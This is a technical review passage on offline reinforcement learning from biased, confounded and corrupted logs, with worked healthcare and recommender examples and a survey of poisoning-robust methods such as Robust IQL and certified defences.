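$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

Here V with a subscript is the policy's expected total of the subscripted quantity, r̃ is the logged reward, whether or not it is correct, and c is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the log and 0 otherwise. The policy must therefore stay within the data for the whole task. If every policy that can do so is good, training will work with any reward. Cloning doesn't account for where an action leads, so it can take a recorded action that reaches, a few steps later, the state where the recording stopped.

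Results from about 16,000 training runs with five algorithms are consistent with this account. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so in most of their datasets longer episodes have higher returns. The researchers also removed the final transition of these episodes before training with false rewards. An algorithm normally counts no reward after a recorded fall, so falling looks better than continuing if all other steps have negative rewards. Without the final transition, falling leads to states outside the data.

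In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the false rewards mostly gave results no better than cloning. False rewards also gave worse results than the true rewards on the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many ways of staying upright, some of them slow. ATAC benefited more from the bias than CQL, which performed poorly with false rewards on Walker2d.

A good Hopper score is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned from the reward. The paper proposes training with all three false rewards, then dividing the best possible return by the difference between that return and the worst of the three results. If the best possible return is 100, the measure is 100/20 = 5 when the worst result is 80, and 100/100 = 1 when the worst result is 0. Calculating it requires a simulator or some other way to test the policies.

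The findings also qualify Park and colleagues' advice to collect varied data. Varied data can raise the best return available to a learner with a correct reward, but they also cover more bad policies, so an incorrect reward does more harm.

Selective recording can even be a safety tool. Li and colleagues took a set of benchmark logs, deleted every transition that had a safety cost, and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies did about as well as the best specialised methods, except on tasks that involve moving in a circle.

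### When the selection does harm

Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a log may also favour behaviour the user doesn't want, in which case even a correct reward would fail to produce the right behaviour. For example, a hospital's records might end when a patient recovers and goes home, but continue for patients who remain ill. A correct reward gives 1 for recovery. If a pessimistic learner treats the ten weeks after discharge as missing data and counts each week as −1, recovery totals −9 and staying on the ward totals 0, so the learner would keep patients ill.

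This is consistent with the paper's theorem that either a correct reward or a helpful bias is enough. The theorem assumes that the log covers whatever the optimal policy would do, but this log has nothing after discharge. The hospital could solve the problem by marking discharge as the end of the task.

Deleting failed episodes causes a different problem because it changes the outcomes that appear to follow an action. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A fast way of placing a mug takes two steps and succeeds 60% of the time, while a slow way takes six steps and succeeds 95% of the time. Their true values are 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49 and 0.95 × 0.53 = 0.50. If someone deletes the failures, both ways appear to succeed every time, so the critic rates the fast way much higher, at 0.81 against 0.53.

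Pessimism offers little protection here because the log has plenty of entries for both actions. The imitation term, however, pushes the policy the other way, toward the slow method. If the operators used each method equally often, the slow one makes up 61% of the remaining log because fewer of its episodes were deleted.

### A drug that helps but looks harmful

A confounder can make a log misleading even when nobody deletes anything. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the log does not record severity. A drug adds ten percentage points to everyone's chance of survival, and physicians give it mostly to those who need it most:

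| Patients | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug | Share who receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Mildly ill | 85% | 95% | 10% |

Nine in ten treated patients are severely ill, so their survival rate is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5%. Only one in ten untreated patients is severely ill, so their survival rate is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 85 = 81.5%. The drug appears to lower survival by 18 points when it actually raises it by 10. The 28-point error equals the difference between the two groups' shares of severe cases (0.8) multiplied by the 35 points by which severe illness reduces survival.

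The critic learns these averages and assigns a higher value to withholding the drug. A policy that follows it achieves 67.5% survival, while giving everyone the drug would achieve 77.5%. With records of 10,000 patients, the standard error of the apparent effect is only about 0.9 points, so the critic's estimate would be precise but wrong. The usual protection against extrapolation error doesn't help, because each option accounts for half the log. In a longer task, the Bellman update would also carry the error back to earlier decisions. For example, the critic would undervalue sending a patient to a ward that uses the drug.

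The imitation term ignores outcomes, so the misleading survival rates don't affect it. But the log doesn't record severity, so the term can't reproduce the physicians' judgement. A cloned policy gives the drug to half of all patients at random. Survival is 72.5%, the same as under the physicians, but only because the drug helps everyone equally. If the drug instead raised survival by 20 points in severe cases and lowered it by 20 points in mild ones, the physicians' choices would raise average survival by 8 points, while the clone's would not raise it at all.

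With a KL penalty, the two terms combine as follows when survival counts as 1 and death as 0:

| Penalty strength α | Drug use, confounded critic | Survival | Drug use, correct critic | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 50% | 72.5% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 71.6% | 55% | 73.0% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 68.9% | 73% | 74.8% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 67.8% | 88% | 76.3% |

As with extrapolation error, a weaker penalty helps only if the critic is right, and the log is the same in both cases.

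### Worst-case bounds and the masked Atari tests

One response is to calculate the worst value an action could have, given the log. For a single decision, the lower bound for an action x is

$$P(x)\,\tilde R(x) + P(\text{not }x)\,a$$

where P(x) is how often the log contains x, R̃(x) is the average reward recorded after it, and a is the lowest possible reward. The log does not show how the drug would have affected the half of patients who did not receive it, so the bound assumes that all of them would have died. That gives 0.5 × 63.5 = 31.75% for the drug and 40.75% for no drug. Assuming the best instead gives upper limits of 81.75% and 90.75%.

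The true values, 77.5% and 67.5%, lie within these ranges. But for a single decision the ranges always overlap, so they are never enough to prove which action is better. A learner that chooses the action with the highest lower bound still wrongly withholds the drug, although its guarantee of at least 40.75% survival is valid.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this bound to longer tasks by also assuming the worst next state, and built it into DQN. They tested the resulting algorithm on 12 Atari games in which a skilled demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, they hid the opponent's paddle and the score from the learner. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better to the learner than they were.

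Their method averaged 1.04 over the 12 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Ordinary DQN trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.10. The method surpassed the demonstrator in seven games. In Pong it scored 21.0, against 20.8 for the demonstrator and −20.8 for ordinary DQN. Giving DQN a memory of earlier frames did not help, and it averaged 0.09.

The method works only if the lowest possible reward is known and the set of actions is finite. These tests did not use a fixed log, because the method collected new examples from the demonstrator throughout training.

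The comparison does not isolate the effect of confounding either. Ordinary DQN often does badly on logged data even when nothing is hidden, and the causal method is strongly pessimistic because it assigns the worst case to every action the demonstrator did not take. Testing CQL on the same masked games would have separated the effect of pessimism from that of confounding.

The bound also favours actions the demonstrator took often. If the worst outcome is 0, an action taken 90% of the time with an average return of 0.5 gets a bound of 0.45, while one taken 10% of the time with a return of 1 gets 0.10. This works well when the demonstrator is skilled, but it would pass on a poor demonstrator's habits.

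### Hidden joint angles and speeds

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, apply a similar idea to simulated robots. They removed measurements, such as a joint angle or a speed, from what the learner sees, although the policy that produced the log had used them. From the log they calculated an upper bound φ(s) on the value of each state. They then trained a policy online with the reward

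$$r + \gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

The added terms reward moves towards promising states without changing which policy is best, so an error in φ can slow learning but does not change the goal. However, this method requires the robot to practise.

Across 18 combinations of robot and missing measurements, the causal method's average score was 1.29 times that of online training without the log. Replacing its bound with CQL's value estimates lowered the ratio to 0.85, so using a log could be worse than having none. On Hopper without its thigh angle, the causal method raised the return from 1,450 to 2,762. With all four position measurements missing, it made almost no difference (305 against 304).

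A learner with a memory of recent observations had a higher average, 1.93, because it could sometimes infer the missing information. On HalfCheetah without one angle, it scored 7,957, against 2,055 for the causal method. But it failed on the more complex robots, and its median was lower, at 0.89 against 1.09.

The theory requires a known upper limit on rewards, and the researchers used the highest reward in the log as that limit. Their practical version also assumes a competent behaviour policy, because it averages over recorded actions instead of searching for the best one.

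### Information from outside the log

Other methods use additional knowledge instead of assuming the worst case. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst sets a limit on how strongly hidden factors could affect the result and calculates the range of possible values. In the drug example, a limit of 30 points on the error would put the drug's effect between −48 and +12. That range includes the true effect of +10, but the analyst still can't tell whether to use the drug. A limit of 20 points gives a range of −38 to +2, which is narrower but excludes the true effect.

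Researchers can get a definite answer from an instrument, which is a factor that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the hospital assigns patients to two wards at random, and one ward gives the drug to 70% of its patients while the other gives it to 30%. Survival would be 74.5% and 70.5%, respectively. Dividing the 4-point difference in survival by the 0.4 difference in drug use recovers the true effect of 10 points. The calculation fails if one ward also has better nurses, and researchers could not detect that from the survival figures alone.

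Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine instruments with proxies (recorded signs of the hidden factor) and negative controls (variables known to lack a particular causal effect). Their method draws on several datasets, because one hospital may have a usable instrument and another a usable proxy. It then chooses a policy pessimistically to allow for the remaining statistical error. The guarantees depend on assumptions about how the datasets relate and whether the proxies carry enough information.

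Sometimes the log contains the confounder but the finished policy may not use it, for instance because the law forbids decisions based on ethnicity. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, show that deleting such a variable before training generally biases the value estimates. Their method keeps it for evaluation and trains a policy that does not need it. Each recorded decision receives the weight

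$$\frac{\text{probability under the new policy, without the variable}}{\text{probability under the behaviour policy, with the variable}}$$

If the hospital's log included severity, an evaluation of a policy of treating everyone would weight treated severe cases by 1/0.9 and treated mild cases by 1/0.1. The weighted survival rate would then be 77.5%, which is correct.

The method assumes that no other confounder is missing and that every action has some minimum probability in every situation. If that minimum is 10%, one factor in the error bound reaches 10¹⁰ after ten decisions, before discounting. Even with accurate estimates, a policy can perform worse because it lacks access to severity. If the drug helped severe cases by 20 points and harmed mild ones by 20, and the two were equally common, a policy with access to severity would gain 10 points on average, while one without it would gain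 nothing. The paper includes a test for the size of this loss, which a hospital could use to decide whether collecting the variable is worthwhile.

### How unequal treatment survives training

Now suppose that nothing is hidden and the critic is exactly right, but physicians treat two groups differently. They give a treatment to 60% of group A and 30% of group B, although it raises survival by 10 points in both. The KL solution from the earlier section multiplies each group's odds of treatment by e^(0.1/α). Because the factor is the same for both groups, it cancels from the ratio:

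$$\frac{\text{odds}_A^{\text{learned}}}{\text{odds}_B^{\text{learned}}} = \frac{\text{odds}_A^{\text{logged}}}{\text{odds}_B^{\text{logged}}}$$

The odds in the log are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5, and training leaves that ratio unchanged at any penalty strength above zero:

| Penalty strength α | Group A treated | Group B treated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| 0.25 | 69% | 39% | 30 |
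| 0.1 | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 76% | 16 |

Both groups receive more treatment, and the gap in percentage points eventually shrinks as both rates approach 100%. When treatment is rare, though, training can widen the gap. At α = 0.05, rates of 10% and 3% become 45% and 19%, so the gap grows from 7 points to 26.

A system that always takes the most probable action can do much worse. At α = 0.25, it would treat everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

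A policy can treat the groups differently only if something in the data distinguishes them. Removing the group label rarely makes them indistinguishable. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, point out that other variables can stand in for the label, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

The algebra proves that a policy that matches the formula inherits the disparity in the log. To measure this inheritance in practice, researchers would need to know the disparity in both the log and the learned policy, and then vary only how closely the policy follows the log. The healthcare studies below do only part of this.

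### Evidence from healthcare

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, analysed a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, software assigned each of 207 patients a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The researchers trained new policies on these records and estimated how many decisions would change if a patient had belonged to another group:

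| Attribute | Policy uses the attribute | Attribute removed | Records adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 44% | 10% | 6% |
| Age | 59% | 10% | 8% |
| Sex | 61% | 8% | 7% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 21% | 16% |

The policies that used demographic attributes gave more treatment to younger, more educated, male and non-Hispanic patients. A fifth of decisions still depended on ethnicity after it was removed as an attribute. The paper suggests one possible explanation is that Hispanic patients report less pain for cultural reasons, so a policy that relies on reported pain would offer them fewer conversations with counsellors.

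To adjust the records, the researchers estimate what each patient's data would have been in every group. If a patient reports a pain level of 4 in a group that averages 5, and another group averages 6, the patient's estimated level there is 5. They also adjust later weeks for the effects of earlier treatment. The policy then receives all the versions together, so its decision no longer depends on the patient's actual group. This assumes that the log contains every confounder and that individual differences add to the group's average.

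The adjustment appeared to reduce returns only slightly. Estimated returns were between 56.9 and 57.1 with it, and between 56.9 and 57.3 for policies that used the attributes. But choosing calls at random scored about 56.6, so even a serious loss would hardly have shown up on this measure. In simulations with artificial data, the fairer policies had lower returns.

These results measure unequal treatment by a learned policy, but they do not show that the policy inherited it. The paper gives no comparable figures for the software that made the original decisions. The training method had no imitation term, so the inequality must have come through the value estimates, which can differ between groups because of real differences in benefit, differences in reporting or chance.

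When a dying patient moves to comfort care, physicians withdraw treatments that would otherwise be appropriate, and the records may omit the reason. Liao and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that a policy trained on such records may recommend withdrawing treatment from patients who could recover. This is plausible, but their paper does not measure how often it happens.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to imitation in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, a study of care management for Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. They predict the risk of harm in each recorded situation and set a separate risk threshold for each group, so that about the same share of every group's records counts as safe. They then train a policy to copy the recorded actions in the safe situations.

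The thresholds worked as intended, counting between 87.5% and 88.1% of situations as safe in every racial group. The policy learned from those situations, but the percentages don't measure who received a phone call or a home visit. If care workers had visited one group less often in situations that counted as safe, the policy would copy that difference. The authors, all affiliated with Waymark, which supplied the data, acknowledge that their method cannot repair bias in the original data.

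The new policy's estimated return was −0.165941, against −0.165938 for ordinary cloning, which suggests that making the policy fairer barely lowered its return. But these estimates deserve little weight, because the researchers used a deliberately simple model that gives similar policies nearly identical scores. A more flexible model gave estimates from −4.3 to 4.2 for a CQL policy, even though a positive return was impossible because no reward in the data was above zero.

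### What fairness rules cost

Fairness can mean equal decisions or equal benefits, and Frauen and colleagues show how far these can diverge. They simulated lending to two groups and trained policies under several rules. The last two rules in the table also aim for equal decisions:

| Rule | Overall value | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Equal decisions only | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
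| Penalty on the gap in value | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Requiring equal decisions removed almost all of the first group's benefit and hardly affected the second group. The last rule equalised the results by halving the second group's benefit, and left the first group no better off than with no rule. The paper proves that no rule can help the worse-off group if the policy may use group membership, because such a policy can already choose the best decisions for each group separately. A rule that forbids using membership can therefore only lower the best achievable values.

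The loss in value was smaller in data from Oregon, which used a lottery in 2008 to offer Medicaid to about 30,000 uninsured adults. Requiring equal decisions for men and women lowered the estimated overall value from 0.137 to 0.130 and the correlation between sex and the policy's recommendations from 0.129 to 0.015. Because the state drew names at random, the original correlation probably came from differences in estimated benefit rather than discrimination in the logged data. The framework allows for a discriminatory behaviour policy, but neither experiment measures how much discrimination a learned policy copies.

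### Popular items in recommender systems

A video recommender also learns from a log of its own past choices. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) separates several sources of imbalance: some items really are more popular, the selection of training data can add to their lead, and recommending them produces more clicks for the next round of training. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) states that recommenders often amplify the imbalance they inherit.

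The KL formula shows when each would happen. Suppose the log contains one video 100 times as often as another. If users like both equally, the learned policy keeps the ratio at 100 to 1. If the critic values the popular one 0.1 higher and α is 0.1, the ratio rises to 272 to 1. Retraining on the new policy's recommendations, with the same values, raises it to 739 to 1.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, come closest to measuring how a learner inherits flaws from logged data. Their experiments penalize uncertainty instead of using an imitation term. A model predicts how much a user will like a video, and the learner subtracts λ times the prediction's uncertainty. Predictions for rarely shown videos are less certain, so those videos are penalized more.

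When the researchers increased the penalty weight λ on data from a Chinese video app, the share of recommendations from the most common categories rose. They also compared two policies trained with the same prediction model. The common categories made up 48% of recommendations with the penalty and 36% without it. On a second dataset the figures were 34% and 31%, a difference within the reported variation.

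This shows that caution can shift recommendations towards common categories, but not that the policy exaggerated the imbalance in its data. Those categories made up about 80% of items in the training data, well above their share of either policy's recommendations.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add a bonus for reaching situations in which earlier recommendations had been varied. These are the results for the first dataset:

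| Policy | Common categories | Reward per video | Videos before the user leaves | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36% | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 48% | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Penalty and variety bonus | 38% | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 |

The bonus reduced the reward per video by about 14% compared with the penalty alone, but users stayed for twice as many videos. On the second dataset, total reward rose only from 10.9 to 11.9.

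The size of the benefit depends on how the simulated users behave. In these tests, a user left as soon as the system repeated a category within a short window, so more varied recommendations were bound to keep users longer. The researchers support this rule with app records showing that users who saw more repetition were less likely to return the next day, even among people who watched similar numbers of videos. That comparison could also be confounded, because people with narrow interests may both see more repetition and have less reason to come back.

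## Corrupted and deliberately poisoned records

A corrupted log contains false entries, unlike the hospital and recommender logs. Researchers call deliberate corruption "poisoning." Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) report in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that altering 1% of a dataset could cut a policy's performance by about 90%.

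### Where each false element enters training

Each log entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The imitation term uses only the state and the action, while the critic uses all four.

A false reward therefore affects the policy through the critic, without changing the imitation target. Suppose a program logs a reward of 5 instead of 0 for one in five broken mugs. The critic then assigns dropping a mug a value of 1 instead of 0, and the Bellman update carries the error back to earlier steps.

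A false next state also makes the critic's target wrong, by γ times the difference between the critic's value estimates for the logged next state and the true one. In a long task, where rewards are near 1 but state values run into the hundreds, one false next state can cause a far larger error than one false reward.

When a record contains a false action, the imitation term pulls the policy towards an action that was never taken, and the critic evaluates that action using the result of a different one. A false state does similar harm by pairing a sound action with the wrong situation.

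This makes a falsely recorded action more harmful than an unskilled one. When a novice sets a mug down two centimetres too far forward, the log records the lower reward, and the critic steers the policy away from that placement. When an operator places the mug correctly but the log records it two centimetres too far forward, the entry still carries the reward for a good placement. If all the entries for that position are false in this way, the critic assigns it as high a value as the correct one. IQL's advantage-based weights don't protect against this either.

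### Displaced averages and robust alternatives

With a squared-error penalty, the imitation term pulls the policy towards the mean recorded action. If a fraction e of the records is displaced by d, the mean becomes

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(a+d) = a + e\,d$$

As with the novices' consistent error, displacing 30% of placements by 2 centimetres moves the target by 0.6 centimetres, however large the log.

The median is harder to shift than the mean. Suppose true placements scatter around the right spot with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and a fault displaces 30% of the records to one side. A displacement of 10 centimetres moves the mean by 3 centimetres and the median by 0.57. A displacement of 2 centimetres moves the mean by 0.6 centimetres and the median by 0.49, so the median helps much less against moderate errors.

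*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to behavior cloning. The method splits the log at random into small batches, compares each batch's average loss under the current policy with its loss under a rival policy, and trains on the batch with the median difference. If a fraction e of the entries is corrupted, a batch may hold at most 1/(3e) entries, so false entries can spoil no more than a third of the batches. At a corruption rate of 10%, the limit is three entries per batch.

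The user must therefore know an upper limit on the corruption rate. The paper states its guarantee for any rate below one half, but above one third the formula gives a batch size of less than one entry. Even with unlimited data, the bound still includes a term that grows with the corruption rate.

In tests on four simulated robots, using 60,000 recorded actions of which up to 20% were false, the method performed nearly as well as cloning from clean expert data. Plain cloning did far worse. As the formula for the mean would predict, enlarging the log from 5,000 to 80,000 entries at 15% corruption did not bring plain cloning up to expert level.

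Robust averages can discard good examples when most records are accurate but show unskilled behaviour. If 90% of placements land at exactly 2 and the other 10% at the best spot, 0, the mean is 1.8 but the median is 2, so the median ignores the good minority as if it were an error. Liu, Tang and colleagues criticise a rival method for giving too little weight to informative entries that are unlikely under the current policy, but their own method can have the same weakness.

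### When closeness protects the learner

Whether imitation helps depends on which element is false. Suppose operators put 90% of mugs in the middle of the shelf, worth 1, and 10% at the edge, worth 0. In one log, false rewards raise the edge's estimated value to 1.5. In another, the rewards are correct, but 30% of all entries record a middle placement as an edge placement. That log shows the middle only 60% of the time, and the critic values the edge at 0.75. A KL penalty then gives these shares of mugs in the middle:

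| Penalty strength α | False rewards | False actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 85% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 95% |

A strong penalty for departing from the logged actions protects a robot from false rewards but also makes it copy false actions. Someone who does not know which part of the data is corrupted cannot tell whether to raise or lower the penalty.

### Robust IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, compared seven algorithms on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They altered one element in 30% of the entries and tested the trained policies in an unaltered simulator. The changes were either random, at a scale of one standard deviation, or adversarial, meaning chosen to do harm. These are the average scores of five of the algorithms over the three robots:

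| Altered element | BC | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, random | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action, random | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward, random | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| Next state, random | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Average, random | 23.7 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Average, adversarial | 20.5 | 21.7 | 26.6 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

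Cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so falsifying either one doesn't affect its score. Random changes lowered its average score by only 0.4%, though that score was already low. EDAC, a pessimistic method that trains many critics and has no imitation term, scored highest with random action noise but collapsed when the states or next states were false. This fits the account above, in which staying close to the data protects against a critic that has learned the wrong values.

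Adversarial changes to actions were much more harmful than random ones, probably because random errors largely cancel out, while deliberately chosen ones may not. Cloning fell from 25.7 to 11.6, IQL from 63.3 to 31.0, and EDAC from 77.1 to 33.4. EDAC has no imitation term, so dropping that term does not fully protect against false actions.

Scores from training on false rewards may overstate how robust a method is to them. Li and colleagues found that pessimistic methods can do well on Hopper and Walker2d even with random rewards, because of where the recorded episodes end.

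Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to the way it trains its policy, by weighted cloning. They prove that corruption costs IQL at most about

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

plus ordinary imitation error, compared with IQL trained on clean data. R is the largest reward, M measures coverage, and ζ is the total corruption over N entries. The bound shrinks with more data only if the corruption per entry also shrinks, which it does not when 30% of every log is false. With R = 1, M = 1 and γ = 0.9, the corruption per entry must be below 0.0025 for the bound to be informative. The proof also assumes that the learner has found the correct values of states despite the corruption, which leaves out much of the damage that false next states do.

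Robust IQL rescales all measurements to a common range and replaces the critic's squared error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. A target that is wrong by 100 pulls the critic 100 times as hard as one that is wrong by 1 under squared error, but equally hard under a Huber loss with a threshold of 1.

The third change in Robust IQL is to train more critics and use a low quantile of their estimates. IQL normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which reduces the influence of corrupted entries because the critics' estimates differ more on those entries. With false next states, however, repeatedly taking the minimum drove the estimates towards extreme negative values. In a test that corrupted all four elements at once, each at a rate of 20%, the Huber loss contributed most.

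### Smaller logs and repaired records

Later tests were less favourable to robust IQL. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, kept the 30% corruption rate but used much smaller logs: 10% of the episodes for the walking robots, 1% for a simulated hand, and some small kitchen datasets. Robust IQL averaged 29.3 across 27 combinations of task and randomly corrupted element, while plain cloning averaged 31.1. A decision transformer, which predicts the next action from recent history and a desired return, averaged 45.1 without any special protection against corruption.

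Random action errors also did more harm in small logs, where they are less likely to cancel out. On one kitchen task, behavior cloning, which ignores rewards, scored 36.0 with false rewards and 3.5 with random action noise.

The paper's own method, the robust decision transformer, scored 57.8. During training, it randomly switches off parts of its internal representation, gives less weight to entries it predicts badly, and eventually replaces the most suspicious actions and rewards with its own predictions. The last two steps rely on false entries standing out, but a rare, excellent action may stand out too. Part of the method's lead comes from using a transformer, since robust IQL improved considerably when the researchers gave its policy one.

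Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ADG* that algorithms did not fully recover even after exactly the corrupted entries were deleted, particularly when the log was small. Methods that learn from sequences failed on episodes broken by the deletions. The researchers instead repair corrupted entries with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. One model identifies suspicious entries, and another learns from the remaining entries and reconstructs the suspicious ones from the steps before and after them.

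Across 12 tasks with random errors in 30% of states, this repair raised scores from 24.9 to 37.4 for plain IQL, from 24.7 to 40.2 for robust IQL and from 51.9 to 57.8 for the robust decision transformer. Without the repair, robust IQL was no better than plain IQL in three of the study's four corruption settings. The repair works only if there are enough clean entries to learn from and the errors look like noise. It would not detect a constant error, such as a camera that always reads two centimetres too far forward, because no entry would look unusual.

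Changing the optimiser can also help. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses an optimiser that favours solutions whose error stays low when the network's weights change slightly. On HalfCheetah with corrupted states, this raised robust IQL's score from 26.0 to 33.7, but it made results worse when training batches were very small.

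### What more data cannot repair

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the corruption rate, the length of the task and the number of state-action pairs, even with unlimited data. In a task with 100 states and four actions, the rarest of the 400 pairs makes up at most 0.25% of the log. If 0.1% of the log is false, those records could therefore be 40% of the records of that pair. This makes rare actions the easiest to misrepresent, including the good ones that imitation already suppresses.

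The same paper shows why a learner may need to know how much corruption to expect. Suppose a log shows 10% of placements in the middle of the shelf, with a 75% success rate, and the rest at the edge, with a 50% success rate. The log may be accurate, or the middle may really succeed 25% of the time and someone may have changed 5% of all entries from failure to success. The learner can't tell which from the log alone, and in either case choosing the wrong position lowers its success rate by 25 percentage points.

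Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this choice without full coverage. Their method needs an upper limit on the corruption rate unless the log has full coverage, and even then the unavoidable loss remains. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Zhang, 2023) extends such guarantees to more general value functions by giving uncertain entries less weight. Its guarantees also require the log to cover a good policy and the learner to know the total corruption.

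These guarantees become useless when a task has more features (measured quantities) than the log has episodes. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) study the case where only a few features affect rewards and transitions, but nobody knows which. The usual pessimistic penalty on each state-action pair must then allow for uncertainty in all the features, and becomes too large. Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor-critic method that applies pessimism without a separate penalty for each pair.

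With a fraction e of episodes corrupted, their bound on the loss is about

$$H^3\sqrt{s\,\kappa\,e}$$

where H is the number of steps, s the number of features that matter and κ a measure of how well the log covers the optimal policy. The earlier bound has the total number of features in place of s. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. It is still very loose. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and perfect coverage, it is informative only if fewer than about one episode in 100,000 is corrupt.

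The result assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features. The estimator that achieves the best bound is impractical to compute. A practical alternative has a squared prediction error that grows with the square root of the corruption rate, so, ignoring constants, a 1% corruption rate adds about 0.1 to the error instead of 0.01.

### A small set of vetted recordings

Trusted data can resolve some of this ambiguity. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) assumes that engineers have a small set of episodes they know to be clean. The method trains a classifier to tell these episodes from those in the main log. If the classifier gives an episode a probability p of coming from the clean set, its weight in cloning is p/(1 − p), kept between 0.001 and 2.

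With a perfect classifier and 30% of episodes corrupted, clean episodes get a weight of 1.43 and corrupted ones get the minimum of 0.001. The earlier 2-centimetre displacement then moves the imitation target by about 0.0006 centimetres instead of 0.6. The user does not need to know the kind of corruption or its rate.

The tests used the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant (a four-legged robot), with between 20% and 100% of the episodes corrupted. The vetted set contained 20% of the available expert episodes. With up to 60% of episodes corrupted, the method kept over 80% of its performance on clean data. On HalfCheetah with every action record corrupted, it earned a return above 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning.

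That last result is hard to reconcile with the method. At 100% corruption the log contains no clean episodes to favour, and according to the paper, the vetted set is used only to determine the weights, not to train the policy. A return of 10,000 is also about 83 on the D4RL scale, more than twice the 37 that cloning from the clean medium data scored in Fujimoto and Gu's tests.

The proven bound is independent of the corruption rate only if the upper limit on weights is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the corrupted fraction. The experiments use a limit of 2, which meets this condition for corruption rates up to 50%. At higher rates the policy may still be sound, because clean episodes can keep 2,000 times the weight of corrupted ones, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

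A vetted set also defines what counts as normal. If it comes from experts and the log comes from average operators, the classifier may reject accurate records of unskilled work as well as false records. That could improve the policy, but the test would then be a poor measure of protection against corruption alone. If the vetted operators never used the middle of the shelf, the weights would suppress episodes in which other operators did.

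### Certified bounds on performance

A certified defence calculates how much harm any corruption up to a given size could do. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit the influence of individual records. If returns lie between 0 and b, the expected return after poisoning is at least

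$$\exp(-\epsilon)\,\bigl(J - b\,\delta\bigr)$$

where J is the expected return of the same noisy training on clean data. The privacy settings ε and δ limit how far the results can shift when a given number of records changes. With J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the guaranteed return is about 48. Covering more altered records requires a larger ε, which weakens the guarantee, or more training noise, which tends to lower J.

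The guarantee against poisoning can cover individual entries changed after collection, or whole episodes tampered with during collection, when one change can affect everything that follows. A separate certificate for single decisions shows that the policy would choose the same action in a given state despite the poisoning.

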